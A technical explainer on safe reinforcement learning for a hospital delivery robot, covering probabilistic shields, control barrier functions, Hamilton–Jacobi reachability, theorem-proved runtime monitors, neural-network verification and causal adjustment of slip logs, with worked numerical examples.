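Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, bring the probabilities back. They use model checking to compute the risk of each decision in the part of the MDP that matters for safety. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, x_h(s) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from state s:

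x_h(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x_{h−1}(s′)

Here x is 1 in bad states, and x₀ is 0 everywhere else. The sum for a single action a is the risk of that action if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if its risk is at most a threshold ε.

The edge cell, in the near lane right beside the top step, is unusually slippery after fresh mopping. "Forward" then leads to a fall with probability 0.10 and "back" with probability 0. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks "forward" and the robot backs away. If the model wrongly puts the probability of a fall from "forward" at 0.04, the shield permits it, and the robot falls on one crossing in ten. The error can't be detected from the shield's operation, because the shield is still working as designed.

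If the true risk is 10%, engineers who estimate it from 50 test crossings will get 4% or less about one time in nine. To guard against such errors, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a robust MDP. It proves that every policy that complies with the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the limit for all transition probabilities the robust MDP allows. Two falls in 50 crossings (4%) give an exact 95% interval that extends to 13.7%, so a robust shield built from that interval would block "forward".

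The threshold can also be relative. The shields of Jansen and colleagues block an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a chosen factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, found that this works badly when the safest action has no risk, because no factor then makes a risky action acceptable. In the edge cell, such a shield would block "forward" even if its risk were one in a million.

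The size of an absolute threshold also affects how a shielded robot behaves and learns. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone faced a 5% chance in every cell that the wind would push it off course. With a threshold of zero, the drone took a long way round a building. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between two buildings, keeping slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and received more reward than with a zero threshold or no shield.

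### Before the choice or after it

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of acceptable actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unacceptable. In the edge cell, a pre-shield offers only "back", whereas a post-shield lets the learner choose "forward" but executes "back" instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TempestPy, a software tool that supports both kinds of shield, given an abstract MDP, a property in a probabilistic temporal logic and a threshold.

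Pre-shields need a learner that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and common algorithms such as PPO have versions that do. Post-shields work with any policy, including one already trained without a shield. During training, though, the learner may choose one action and the robot take another, so the reward has to go to the right one. If the learner chooses "forward" and the shield substitutes "back", the reward belongs to "back". For "forward", Alshiekh and colleagues consider either a penalty or the same reward. A penalty discourages the learner from choosing "forward" but doesn't guarantee that it will stop, and the same reward gives it no reason to stop. Either way, the shield has to stay on when the robot is deployed.

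Alshiekh and colleagues also show that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges with a shield, because the shield and the MDP together form another MDP. The learner must be able to observe the shield's state, and the replacement actions must follow a fixed rule. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, warn that policy-gradient methods can settle on a poor policy behind a shield, even with perfect safety information. The two results are compatible because this failure occurs when a program updates the policy as though the policy had directly sampled the actions that got through the shield. The convergence argument doesn't cover that case, since it requires the shield to be treated as part of the environment.

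### Acceptable decisions and unacceptable runs

On a longer route that passes four stairwells, each crossing might carry a 4% risk of a fall, with the shield's threshold set at 5%. The shield permits every crossing because its risk calculation assumes the robot will take the safest option afterwards, which is to turn back and take no further risk. But the shield does not enforce this at the next decision, so a robot that never turns back has about a 15% probability of falling on the trip.

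A shield can enforce a limit on the risk of a whole run if it remembers the risks already taken and blocks further ones once the allowance is used up. Such a shield is stricter than one that applies a threshold to each decision, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can limit the risk of whole runs and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Their counterexample has five states. In a robot version of it, a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut that always ends in a fall and a detour that never does, and the limit on the probability of falling is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one of the floors meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both always falls. When the robot proposes the shortcut on the upper floor, the shield cannot tell from the robot's history what it would have done on the lower one. If the shield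 blocks the shortcut on either floor, it interferes with a safe policy, and if it permits the shortcut on both, it also permits the policy that always falls.

When the limit is zero, the two guarantees don't conflict, so the worst-case game can provide both. For other limits, Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as dangerously as possible wherever the robot did not go. This bounds the risk of the run, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows no risk. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not bound the risk.

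The more useful compromise is to decide in advance where the robot may take the risk, for example only on the upper floor. The algorithm starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through recorded decisions, each with the history that led to it. For each one, it provisionally permits the decision, recomputes the highest probability of a fall under any permitted policy, and keeps the permission only if that probability is within the limit. The records can come from old logs or from the shielded robot's own earlier runs. In the second case, the shield may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit the shortcut on whichever floor the robot reached, and the robot would always fall.

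Heck and colleagues tested this on a five-by-three grid with slippery floors and a pit. An agent trained without regard to safety fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. With a risk limit of 10%, a shield that allowed no risk permitted 2% of the agent's choices. A shield updated between runs permitted 20%, and the agent's risk was 10%. On a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, a shield with a threshold on each decision permitted every choice, and the agent failed with probability 47.9%. The shield updated between runs kept this to 1% and still permitted 79% of choices. Even on the most demanding benchmark, it answered about 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for many robots. However, the guarantee assumes that the MDP is fully known.

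*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also bounds the risk over whole runs, during and after learning, for finite MDPs whose safety-relevant dynamics are known. It avoids linear programming, which scales poorly and was the basis of earlier strict guarantees. *ProSh* (2025) adds a risk allowance to the state and needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

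### Noisy sensors

In the hospital corridor, a "wet" report from the camera software means a 64% chance that the floor is wet. An ordinary shield needs a yes or a no, so the engineers have to round this to "wet". Yang and colleagues use the probability itself. They write the safety rules as a probabilistic logic program, a set of logical rules in which facts can have probabilities. In their example, a car has an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.9 if it accelerates towards one, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. The shield then adjusts the whole policy:

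π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator is the probability that the original policy acts safely in state s. The formula makes actions that are safer than average more likely and the others less likely. By the program's estimate, the adjusted policy is always at least as safe as the original. Because the formula is differentiable, the learner can also pass gradients through the shield during training, with an added penalty for policies that remain unsafe.

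In three simulated domains with noisy sensors, the method had 51.3% fewer violations than unshielded PPO and 24.5% fewer than a shield that rounded the readings. The sensors were more than 99% accurate, so even small errors made rounding less safe. The rounding shield did worst in a car-racing task, where it caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the readings did not capture the car's inertia.

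The formula protects much less against rare but serious harm. If the robot in the edge cell would go forward with probability 80%, and the camera reports "wet", then "forward" is safe with probability 0.936 and "back" with probability 1. The adjusted policy still goes forward 78.9% of the time. A risk threshold of 0.05 would block "forward" completely, since its risk is 0.064, but would allow it after a "dry" report, when the risk would be about 0.008. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation. When Yang and colleagues extended the safety program from one step to four, the compiled program grew from 116 to 373,676 units and its evaluation time rose from 0.01 to about 27 seconds.

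### Limits on speed, braking and jerk

A robot one cell from the stairs is safe if it is parked and in danger if it is moving fast, so a rule about position alone is not enough. In the example of the ward opposite the stairs, the speed was simply part of the state. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, derive it from recent positions instead. With a time step Δτ, speed and acceleration are

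v = (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) / Δτ and a = (sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂) / Δτ²

A robot at 0, 2 and 3 metres in successive seconds has slowed from 2 to 1 metre per second, so its acceleration is −1 metre per second squared. Calculating jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, requires four positions. The hospital could limit acceleration and jerk to keep the robot from braking so hard that its medicines fall to the floor.

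A limit on the k-th derivative is therefore a rule about k + 1 consecutive positions. Cano and colleagues turn it into an ordinary safety game by treating short histories as states. They prove that storing the k most recent states, including the current one, is always enough for a shield, and that some games require all k. Combining the limits can also make more states dangerous. A robot that could stop before the stairs by braking hard may not be able to stop in time under the braking limit, so it has to start braking earlier.

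In the worst case, the number of operations grows as |S|ᵏ⁺¹ × |A|, where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions. In practice, most sequences of positions are impossible because the robot can move only so far in one step. Cano and colleagues reduce the work further by solving for the speed limit first, discarding every history that breaks it, and then doing the same for acceleration and each higher derivative. For a simulated car on a grid of about 65,000 positions, with limits up to the fourth derivative, this took 24 seconds, while solving for all the limits at once took longer than the minute allowed. With a higher top speed and looser limits, no histories could be discarded early, and both methods ran out of time.

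### What the guarantee rests on

The finite model has to include everything the real robot could do. If the edge cell is 50 centimetres wide, the robot may be anywhere from a few centimetres to almost half a metre from the top step, so the model has to give the whole cell the risk of its most dangerous point. If the engineers use an average, the shield will permit moves that are too dangerous near the step. The real robot may also do something the model omits, such as sliding three cells when the model allows two. Alshiekh and colleagues count any such case as a win for the shield, since it only has to work in environments that match the model. The mismatch can be detected from the observations, but by then the robot may be on the stairs. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking or taking the least risky action.

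The transition probabilities must also be right, as the 0.04 in the edge cell showed. A shield from the worst-case game doesn't use probabilities, so errors in them can't affect it, but it still depends on a complete list of outcomes.

If the labels are wrong, the shield may allow an action that is unsafe in the robot's actual state. The camera software misses 30% of wet floors, so a shield that relies on it would let the robot go forward on those floors, at the full 10% risk each time. Engineers can instead compute a shield from a POMDP. Könighofer and colleagues report that this is feasible for non-trivial examples if the shield is conservative, meaning it may block some safe actions.

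Finally, the specification has to cover the harms that matter. "Back" has zero risk in the edge cell only because the rule covers just the stairwell. If a patient is standing behind the robot, the shield may replace a possible fall with a certain collision and still satisfy its specification. The specification also doesn't require the robot to do its task, so a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies it.

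### How the computation grows

The time to compute a shield grows linearly with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A corridor 20 metres long and 3 metres wide has 6,000 cells of 10 by 10 centimetres. With eight headings and five speeds, a robot in that corridor has 240,000 possible states. Adding the position of one pedestrian gives 1.44 billion, which is in the range that Könighofer and colleagues describe as the state of the art, and a second pedestrian gives 8.6 trillion. A single wet-or-dry variable for the whole floor doubles the number of states, while a separate one for each square metre multiplies it by 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

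Engineers keep these models small by leaving out everything that does not affect safety, such as the robot's destination, as Jansen and colleagues do. Another option is to evaluate actions only as they come up, over a limited number of future steps. With either method, a finer grid still requires more computation. With one pedestrian in the model, halving the width of the grid cells multiplies the number of states by 16.

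## Barrier functions, reachability and neural-network verification for continuous motion

A shield depends on a finite list of states, and with one pedestrian the corridor's list already has 1.44 billion entries. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so even ten values for each give 10¹⁴ states, and ten values are far too coarse for a gripper near someone's hand. The commands are also continuous, such as 0.43 metres per second rather than "slow" or "fast".

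Control engineers work directly with equations of motion, usually written as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u is the command, f gives the change without any command, and g gives the command's effect. For rules about real-valued quantities, Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL whose basic facts are thresholds on measurements. One such rule is "the distance d to the stairwell is at least 0.5 metres throughout the next 60 seconds". The margin by which a run satisfies the rule is called its robustness. If the robot's closest approach is 0.57 metres, the robustness is 0.07 metres.

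### The barrier condition

Let h = d − 0.5, in metres, so the robot obeys the rule as long as h ≥ 0. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the theory to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under this theorem, a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 exactly when h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0. This restricts the robot only when it is exactly half a metre from the stairs, where it must stop approaching at once. Some later methods required that h never decrease, which would forbid the robot to move towards the stairs even from five metres away.

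The modern condition lies between the two:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here α is a positive number, though more generally any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh. If every state has an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. The fastest permitted approach to h = 0 is dh/dt = −αh, which gives h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). With α = 1 per second, h halves every 0.7 seconds but never reaches zero. Any other motion that satisfies the condition keeps h at or above this curve, so a robot that starts inside the set stays there.

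Ames and colleagues also give a converse result, that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, then the function h that defines the set is a control barrier function, provided h is smooth and its slope is not zero on the boundary. The barrier condition also specifies how the robot must move if noise pushes it outside the set. At d = 0.4, h is −0.1, and the robot must back away at 0.1 metres per second or more.

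### The nearest permitted command

If the motors follow speed commands exactly, h falls at the approach speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. At d = 0.7 metres, with α = 1 per second, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. If a learned policy proposes 0.8 metres per second, the safety filter cuts it to 0.2.

In general the filter solves an optimisation problem at every time step:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

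This is a quadratic program, because the objective is a square and the constraint is linear in u. Computers solve small ones in milliseconds. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the later use of barrier functions on an F-16 test jet, the X-62A VISTA. If the hospital robot proposes moving at 0.8 metres per second towards the stairs and 0.5 along the corridor, the filter changes only the speed towards the stairs, and the robot carries on past the stairwell.

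A larger α makes the filter intervene later. At 0.7 metres away, the robot could approach at 0.8 metres per second with α = 4, but only 0.2 metres per second with α = 1. A robot that follows the limit exactly decelerates at α times its speed, so it would have to brake at 0.2 metres per second squared with α = 1 and at 3.2 metres per second squared with α = 4, which a wet floor may not allow.

### Errors in speed, position and timing

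If the actual speed may differ from the command by 0.1 metres per second, a command of 0.2 could produce an approach at 0.3. The filter has to allow for the largest error, so it permits commands only up to 0.1. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form, which subtracts from dh/dt the largest effect a bounded disturbance can have on it, then compares the result with −αh.

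A filter without this allowance degrades gradually. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that it still keeps the system inside a relaxed version of the safe set. If a constant error of 0.1 metres per second pushes the robot towards the stairs, h settles no lower than −0.1, so the robot stays at least 0.4 metres away. That may be close enough if the half-metre rule already included a safety margin.

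The distance d is also an estimate. Garg and colleagues assume an estimator whose error stays within a known bound, and their filter picks a command that is safe in every state within that bound. If the reading can be off by five centimetres, a robot at a measured 0.7 metres might be at 0.65, so the speed limit drops from 0.1 to 0.05 metres per second. They tested the method on a quadrotor flying a figure of eight with a physical barrier across its path. The quadrotor slowed but still crashed with an ordinary barrier filter, and stayed clear with the robust one. The flight shows that allowing for estimation error helps. However, the estimator was an extended Kalman filter, which does not generally have a guaranteed error bound, so the theorem's main assumption remains unproven for that aircraft.

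The derivation also assumes that the command changes continuously, but a computer sends a new one only at intervals. If the filter updated every two seconds, the robot at 0.7 metres from the stairs, moving at 0.2 metres per second, would travel 0.4 metres before the next update and end up 0.3 metres from them. Garg and colleagues restore the guarantee by tightening the condition by a margin that grows with the interval. If the margin is too large, there may be no available command that satisfies the tightened condition.

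### Acceleration and limited brakes

Motors produce force, so the command sets the robot's acceleration rather than its velocity. The derivative dh/dt = −v then no longer contains the command, so the barrier condition cannot restrict the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the basic method works only if the first derivative of h depends on the command, and refers to high-order barrier functions for other cases.

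These apply the same idea twice. With α = 1, let ψ = dh/dt + h = h − v, and require dψ/dt ≥ −ψ. If a is the acceleration towards the stairs, this becomes a ≤ h − 2v. At 0.7 metres and 0.2 metres per second, a must be −0.2 or lower, so the robot has to brake. The guarantee requires both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0 at the start. A robot that arrives at 0.7 metres moving at 0.8 metres per second has ψ = −0.6, so the theorem does not cover it.

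There might be no command that stops the robot in time. Stopping it within 0.2 metres takes a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, and if the wet floor allows only 1, the quadratic program has no solution that the brakes can carry out. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that engineers can run in advance to certify a region where the program always has a solution, for systems with linear equations and linear safety limits. The problem is still open for reinforcement learning in general. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists infeasible programs among the unsolved difficulties of barrier filters, along with deadlock, in which the filter halts the robot permanently.

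### Backup manoeuvres

One way to respect the brakes is to build them into h. Ames, Coogan and colleagues start from an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h(x) as the smallest margin the robot would ever have if it began the manoeuvre now. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared,

h = d − 0.5 − v²/2

At 0.8 metres per second the robot needs 0.32 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 0.82 metres from the stairs. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this h is a valid barrier and the manoeuvre is always a permitted command, so the quadratic program always has a solution.

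For complicated robots, nobody can write h as a formula, so a predictive safety filter uses a simulation instead. At each step, it simulates one step of the proposed command, followed by the backup manoeuvre until the robot stands still. If the whole simulated path respects the limits, the robot executes the command; otherwise it executes the backup that passed the check one step earlier. The robot therefore always has a checked backup, as long as the first check succeeds, the model is right and standing still is safe. To allow for disturbances, the filter has to check a band of possible paths around the simulated one.

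This takes far less computation than examining every state, because the filter checks only paths from the robot's current state, but the result depends on the manoeuvre. A filter that can only brake will reject a command even if the robot could have followed it and then swerved to safety.

Looking ahead can also prevent deadlock. In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, two cars approached an intersection. An ordinary barrier filter chose the safest command for that instant alone, so both cars stopped and neither got across. A filter that predicted when the cars would be closest slowed one and sped up the other, and both got across. It took about 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 400 for a planner that optimised the whole path and performed similarly.

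### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability considers all the robot's possible responses, not just full braking, by treating the problem as a game between the robot and a disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure within a given time, whatever the robot does. The disturbance can react instantly to each command, so the result covers the worst case.

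Suppose the robot in the corridor can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and a slope or push can reduce this by up to 0.2. It can then count on only 0.8, so it needs v²/1.6 metres to stop from speed v. At d = 0.7 metres, a slope or push can force a failure if the robot is moving towards the stairs faster than about 0.57 metres per second. The barrier with α = 1 limited it to 0.2 there, so reachability permits nearly three times the speed. According to *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the states outside the tube for an unlimited horizon form the largest set in which a controller can keep the system. A robot that uses this whole set will sometimes brake as hard as it can at the last possible moment.

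The computation finds a value V for each state, which is the smallest margin the robot will have over the remaining time if both sides play as well as possible. The tube contains the states where V ≤ 0. With no time left, V is simply the present margin. The solver then works backwards in small time steps. At each state it computes the rate at which V would change under the robot's best command and the worst disturbance, which is

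H = maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)

where w is the disturbance and f now includes its effect. It updates V accordingly, without ever letting V exceed the present margin. This resembles the backward calculation for a shield, with slopes in place of lists of successor states, and it also yields the robot's best command in every state.

The classical solver stores V on a grid to find the slopes, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, distance and speed need 10,000 points. Six dimensions need 10¹² points, or about eight terabytes of memory, and the seven-joint arm would need 10²⁸ points. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. For systems that split into independent parts, it avoids this limit without approximation by solving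 each part separately and recombining the results. An arm does not split this way because moving one joint puts loads on the others.

A neural network can replace the grid. DeepReach trains one to satisfy the equation for V at randomly sampled states. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. But a small average error does not guarantee safety. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, point out that DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can put V too high and label an unsafe state safe. Their method penalises overestimates separately and aims for a value slightly too low, by a margin ε. On four simulated systems, the largest of which was a 13-dimensional quadrotor, it had the lowest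 rate of unsafe states labelled safe and the fewest collisions of the methods compared.

Givens and colleagues also state that a proof would require a bound δ on how much the network violates the equation in the dangerous direction in any state. With that bound, treating all states with V ≤ δT as unsafe, where T is the time horizon, is certain to include the whole true tube. But engineers can measure the violation at only finitely many states, so the bound, and therefore the guarantee, holds only with some probability.

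### Theorem proving and runtime monitors

A robot's program makes decisions at separate moments, while its motion is continuous. Such a combination is called a hybrid system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) prove safety for one with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks each logical step by computer. The statement to prove has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe

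which means that if the start condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds of control followed by motion. The proof works with symbols, so it covers every position, speed and braking rate that meets the stated conditions, and it needs no grid.

Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it. The same model could describe the hospital robot following a trolley. The robot may always brake. It may speed up for one more control period only if, at the end of that period, it would still have room to match the trolley's speed by braking. Suppose the robot is closing in at 1 metre per second, can speed up at 0.5 metres per second squared, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and decides once a second. If it speeds up for one second, it will be closing in at 1.5 metres per second and the gap will have shrunk by 1.25 metres. Braking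 to match the trolley's speed would take another 1.125 metres, so the rule permits acceleration only if the gap is at least 2.375 metres. The proof shows that every sequence of permitted choices is safe, and the learner then looks for a good one among them.

A tool called ModelPlex derives two checks from the proved model, and both run on the robot. The controller monitor tests whether a proposed action is permitted. The model monitor tests whether the last observed movement fits the model's equations. As long as the movements fit, the learner chooses only among permitted actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it then reaches no unsafe state, even during training. When a movement doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action.

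This last rule looks dangerous near a stairwell, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend braking as a fallback in similar situations. Fulton and Platzer argue that once the model has failed, there is no longer reason to trust its list of permitted actions. On spilled oil, for example, the list might allow only braking when steering would be better. They also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states where the model holds.

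They tested the method in simulation with a simple learning algorithm. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states, excluding those from which a crash was unavoidable. The ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them and the monitored one from none. But the monitored car was safe mostly because it stayed too far behind, losing contact with the car in front from 12,375 states and doing the job properly from only 473. When the simulator shifted the car's position with a probability of 5%, which the model did not include, the monitored learner crashed from 5 states and the ordinary one from 10,561. With a 50% probability of a shift, the variant that steered back towards the model crashed from 34 states and the original from 41, but this difference is too small to show which is better.

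The proof assumes that the robot observes its full state. The simplest model monitor also requires measured speed and position to match the equations exactly, so sensor noise on a real robot would trigger an alarm at almost every step. Engineers would have to add a tolerance and prove the model safe with that tolerance included.

### Bounding the outputs of a neural network

The methods so far correct the policy's commands without examining the policy itself. Sometimes engineers can also prove properties of the policy's neural network. They choose a range of inputs and compute, layer by layer, a range that must contain every output those inputs can produce.

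Suppose a network has one input, the distance d, and two hidden units. One computes max(0, d − 0.5), the other max(0, 0.9 − d), and the commanded speed is their sum minus 0.2. The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.3 metres per second when d is between 0.6 and 0.8 metres. If they bound each unit separately, each lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the speed lies between 0 and 0.4, which is too loose to prove the limit. The actual speed is 0.2 throughout this range, because one unit rises as the other falls, but the calculation does not account for that relationship. If the engineers split the range at 0.7 and repeat the calculation on each half, both halves give a speed between 0.1 and 0.3, which proves the limit.

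The same network breaks the barrier condition v ≤ d − 0.5. At 0.6 metres it commands 0.2, but the condition permits at most 0.1, and a verifier can return this case as a counterexample. A network that passes such a check over the whole range of states needs no filter to enforce the condition.

Splitting the input region works in principle for any rule that holds with some margin, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Exact methods instead consider which hidden units are active. A network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good solvers can rule out most of them early. Fulton and Platzer add that analysing a finished policy does not improve safety during training.

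A rule about motion is harder to prove than one about a single command. The verifier has to start from a set of states, bound the network's commands, use the equations of motion to bound the next states, and repeat. Overestimates accumulate, so after many steps the computed set may include the stairwell even if the robot can't reach it. Camera images are a different problem because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a wet floor. A proof can cover small changes to the pixels of a given picture, but a new kind of reflection changes them too much to be covered.

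### Learned certificates, proved and tested

Engineers can also train a second network to serve as the barrier. Its output should be negative in unsafe states and non-negative where the robot starts, and wherever the output is non-negative, some available command should satisfy the barrier condition. If all three properties hold in every state, the network is a control barrier function. A verifier either proves the properties or returns a state where one of them fails, and the engineers then add that state to the training data and retrain the network.

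If the equations and the barrier are polynomials, software can search for a barrier together with a sum of squares that serves as its proof. The proof relies on the fact that a polynomial equal to a sum of squares can never be negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues cite a barrier for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control that researchers computed this way.

Many learned barriers are never checked this way. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a model of the robot's motion and a barrier at the same time. They train the barrier with a sensor that marks nearby states as safe or unsafe, and a planner discards simulated paths that violate the barrier condition. They prove a bound on the probability that the robot leaves the barrier's safe set within a fixed number of steps.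 In simulation, the method outperformed the methods it was compared with.

The theorem applies if the barrier condition holds on average for the real robot at every step and the random variation in h is limited. But the planner enforces the condition only in the learned model. The set that the theorem protects is also a learned approximation and may include part of the stairwell.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound can be loose. Suppose h starts near its maximum of one, does not fall on average and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step. The theorem that Kaypak and colleagues build on gives an upper bound of 48% on the probability of leaving the set within 100 steps. Their own version, for Gaussian disturbances, lowers the bound to about 21%.

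Testing a learned barrier on many random states is weaker evidence of safety than proving it correct. If tests on a million random states find no violation, engineers can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about three states per million drawn in the same way. But a robot does not visit states at random. If the barrier is wrong in a small region that offers a faster route, a learner rewarded for speed will tend to go there more and more often. A proof rules out such regions in the model of the robot and its environment, though not necessarily in the real system.

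### What the engineers have to know

| Method | Dynamics | Disturbance | Actuator limits | State estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Equations of motion | A bound, subtracted from the permitted rate | Built into h, or the filter may find no command | An error bound |
| Predictive filter | A simulator that is accurate until the robot stops | A bound, to widen the simulated path | What the backup manoeuvre can achieve | An error bound |
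| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Equations for the whole region | A bound, for the worst-case opponent | The full range of commands | Full state, or an extra margin |
| Theorem proving with monitors | Equations and the program's choices | Written into the model | Symbols in the proof, with real values at runtime | Exact, in Fulton and Platzer's version |
| Bounds on network outputs | Needed only for rules about motion | A bound, for rules about motion | Any limit applied to the network's output | A range that contains the true input |
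| Learned certificate | Equations for a proof, data for a test | A bound for a proof | The full range of commands | An error bound |

The disturbance bound is often the hardest of these to obtain, because measurements alone cannot establish a maximum. A speed error that follows a Gaussian distribution, for example, has no maximum. If its standard deviation is 0.033 metres per second, it exceeds 0.1 metres per second towards the stairs about once in 820 commands, or every 82 seconds at ten independent commands a second. One such error moves the robot by about a centimetre and hardly matters. But a patch of oil or a sloping floor can push the error past the bound for several seconds at a time, and tests may miss this because the test floor has neither.

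## What causal models can and cannot establish about a robot's actions

Once the hospital's robot is in service, it logs every trip. Suppose the logs cover 200 trips, with the speed mode, the state of the floor and whether the wheels slipped:

| Floor | Slow mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 9 slips in 90 trips (10%) | 3 in 10 (30%) |
| Dry | 0 in 10 (0%) | 2 in 90 (2.2%) |
| All trips | 9 in 100 (9%) | 5 in 100 (5%) |

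Fast mode has a higher slip rate than slow mode on both wet and dry floors, but a lower rate over all trips. This happens because the operators chose slow mode on 90 of the 100 wet trips and on only 10 of the 100 dry ones. An engineer who had only the bottom row might conclude that driving faster prevents slips. A shield based on that row, with an 8% threshold, would block slow mode and permit fast mode.

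### Equations, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model describes how such numbers come about. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, it consists of the variables of interest, some unobserved background variables, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each variable of interest. For the slip log, the functions are:

- W ← f(U₁): whether the floor is wet
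- X ← g(W, U₂): the speed the operator chooses
- Y ← h(W, X, U₃): whether the robot slips

U₁, U₂ and U₃ stand for all other influences, such as the cleaners' schedule or the operator's mood. The arrows run one way because the floor's wetness influences the operator's choice of speed, but not the other way round.

A causal graph shows only which variables influence which, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. Here the arrows are W → X, W → Y and X → Y. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unmeasured background cause. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the missing arrows encode the assumptions. The arrow X → Y means only that speed may affect slipping, but the lack of an arrow from X to W means that speed does not affect wetness.

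An intervention, do(X = fast), replaces the function for X with the constant "fast" and leaves the other functions unchanged. The robot then drives fast on every floor, so wetness, the confounder, no longer influences its speed. In the log, fast trips were usually on dry floors. A policy is also an intervention, since it replaces the operator's function with a rule such as "slow when wet". A counterfactual also changes the function for X, but it keeps the background variables at the values they had on one particular trip.

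### Backdoor adjustment

The slip rate in the log and the slip rate under an intervention differ only in how they weight the two kinds of floor:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, w) P(w | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, w) P(w)

Both sums run over w, which is wet or dry. The upper formula weights each floor by how often it occurred at that speed, and only 10% of the fast trips were on wet floors. The lower one, the backdoor adjustment formula, weights each floor by how often it occurs overall, which is half the time. It gives

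- fast: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.2% = 16.1%
- slow: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0% = 5%

Fast mode therefore causes about three times as many slips as slow mode. The same table also gives the slip rates of untried policies, such as 6.1% for "slow when wet, fast when dry". If only one floor in five were wet, the rates would be 7.8% for fast mode and 2% for slow mode, assuming that speed and wetness still affect slipping in the same way.

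The formula is valid if X does not influence any of the adjustment variables and those variables block every "backdoor" path, meaning every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Wetness meets both conditions in this graph. Braking force would fail the first, because driving fast leads to hard braking. Hard braking also leads to slips, so an engineer who compared only trips with equally hard braking would miss part of the harm that speed does.

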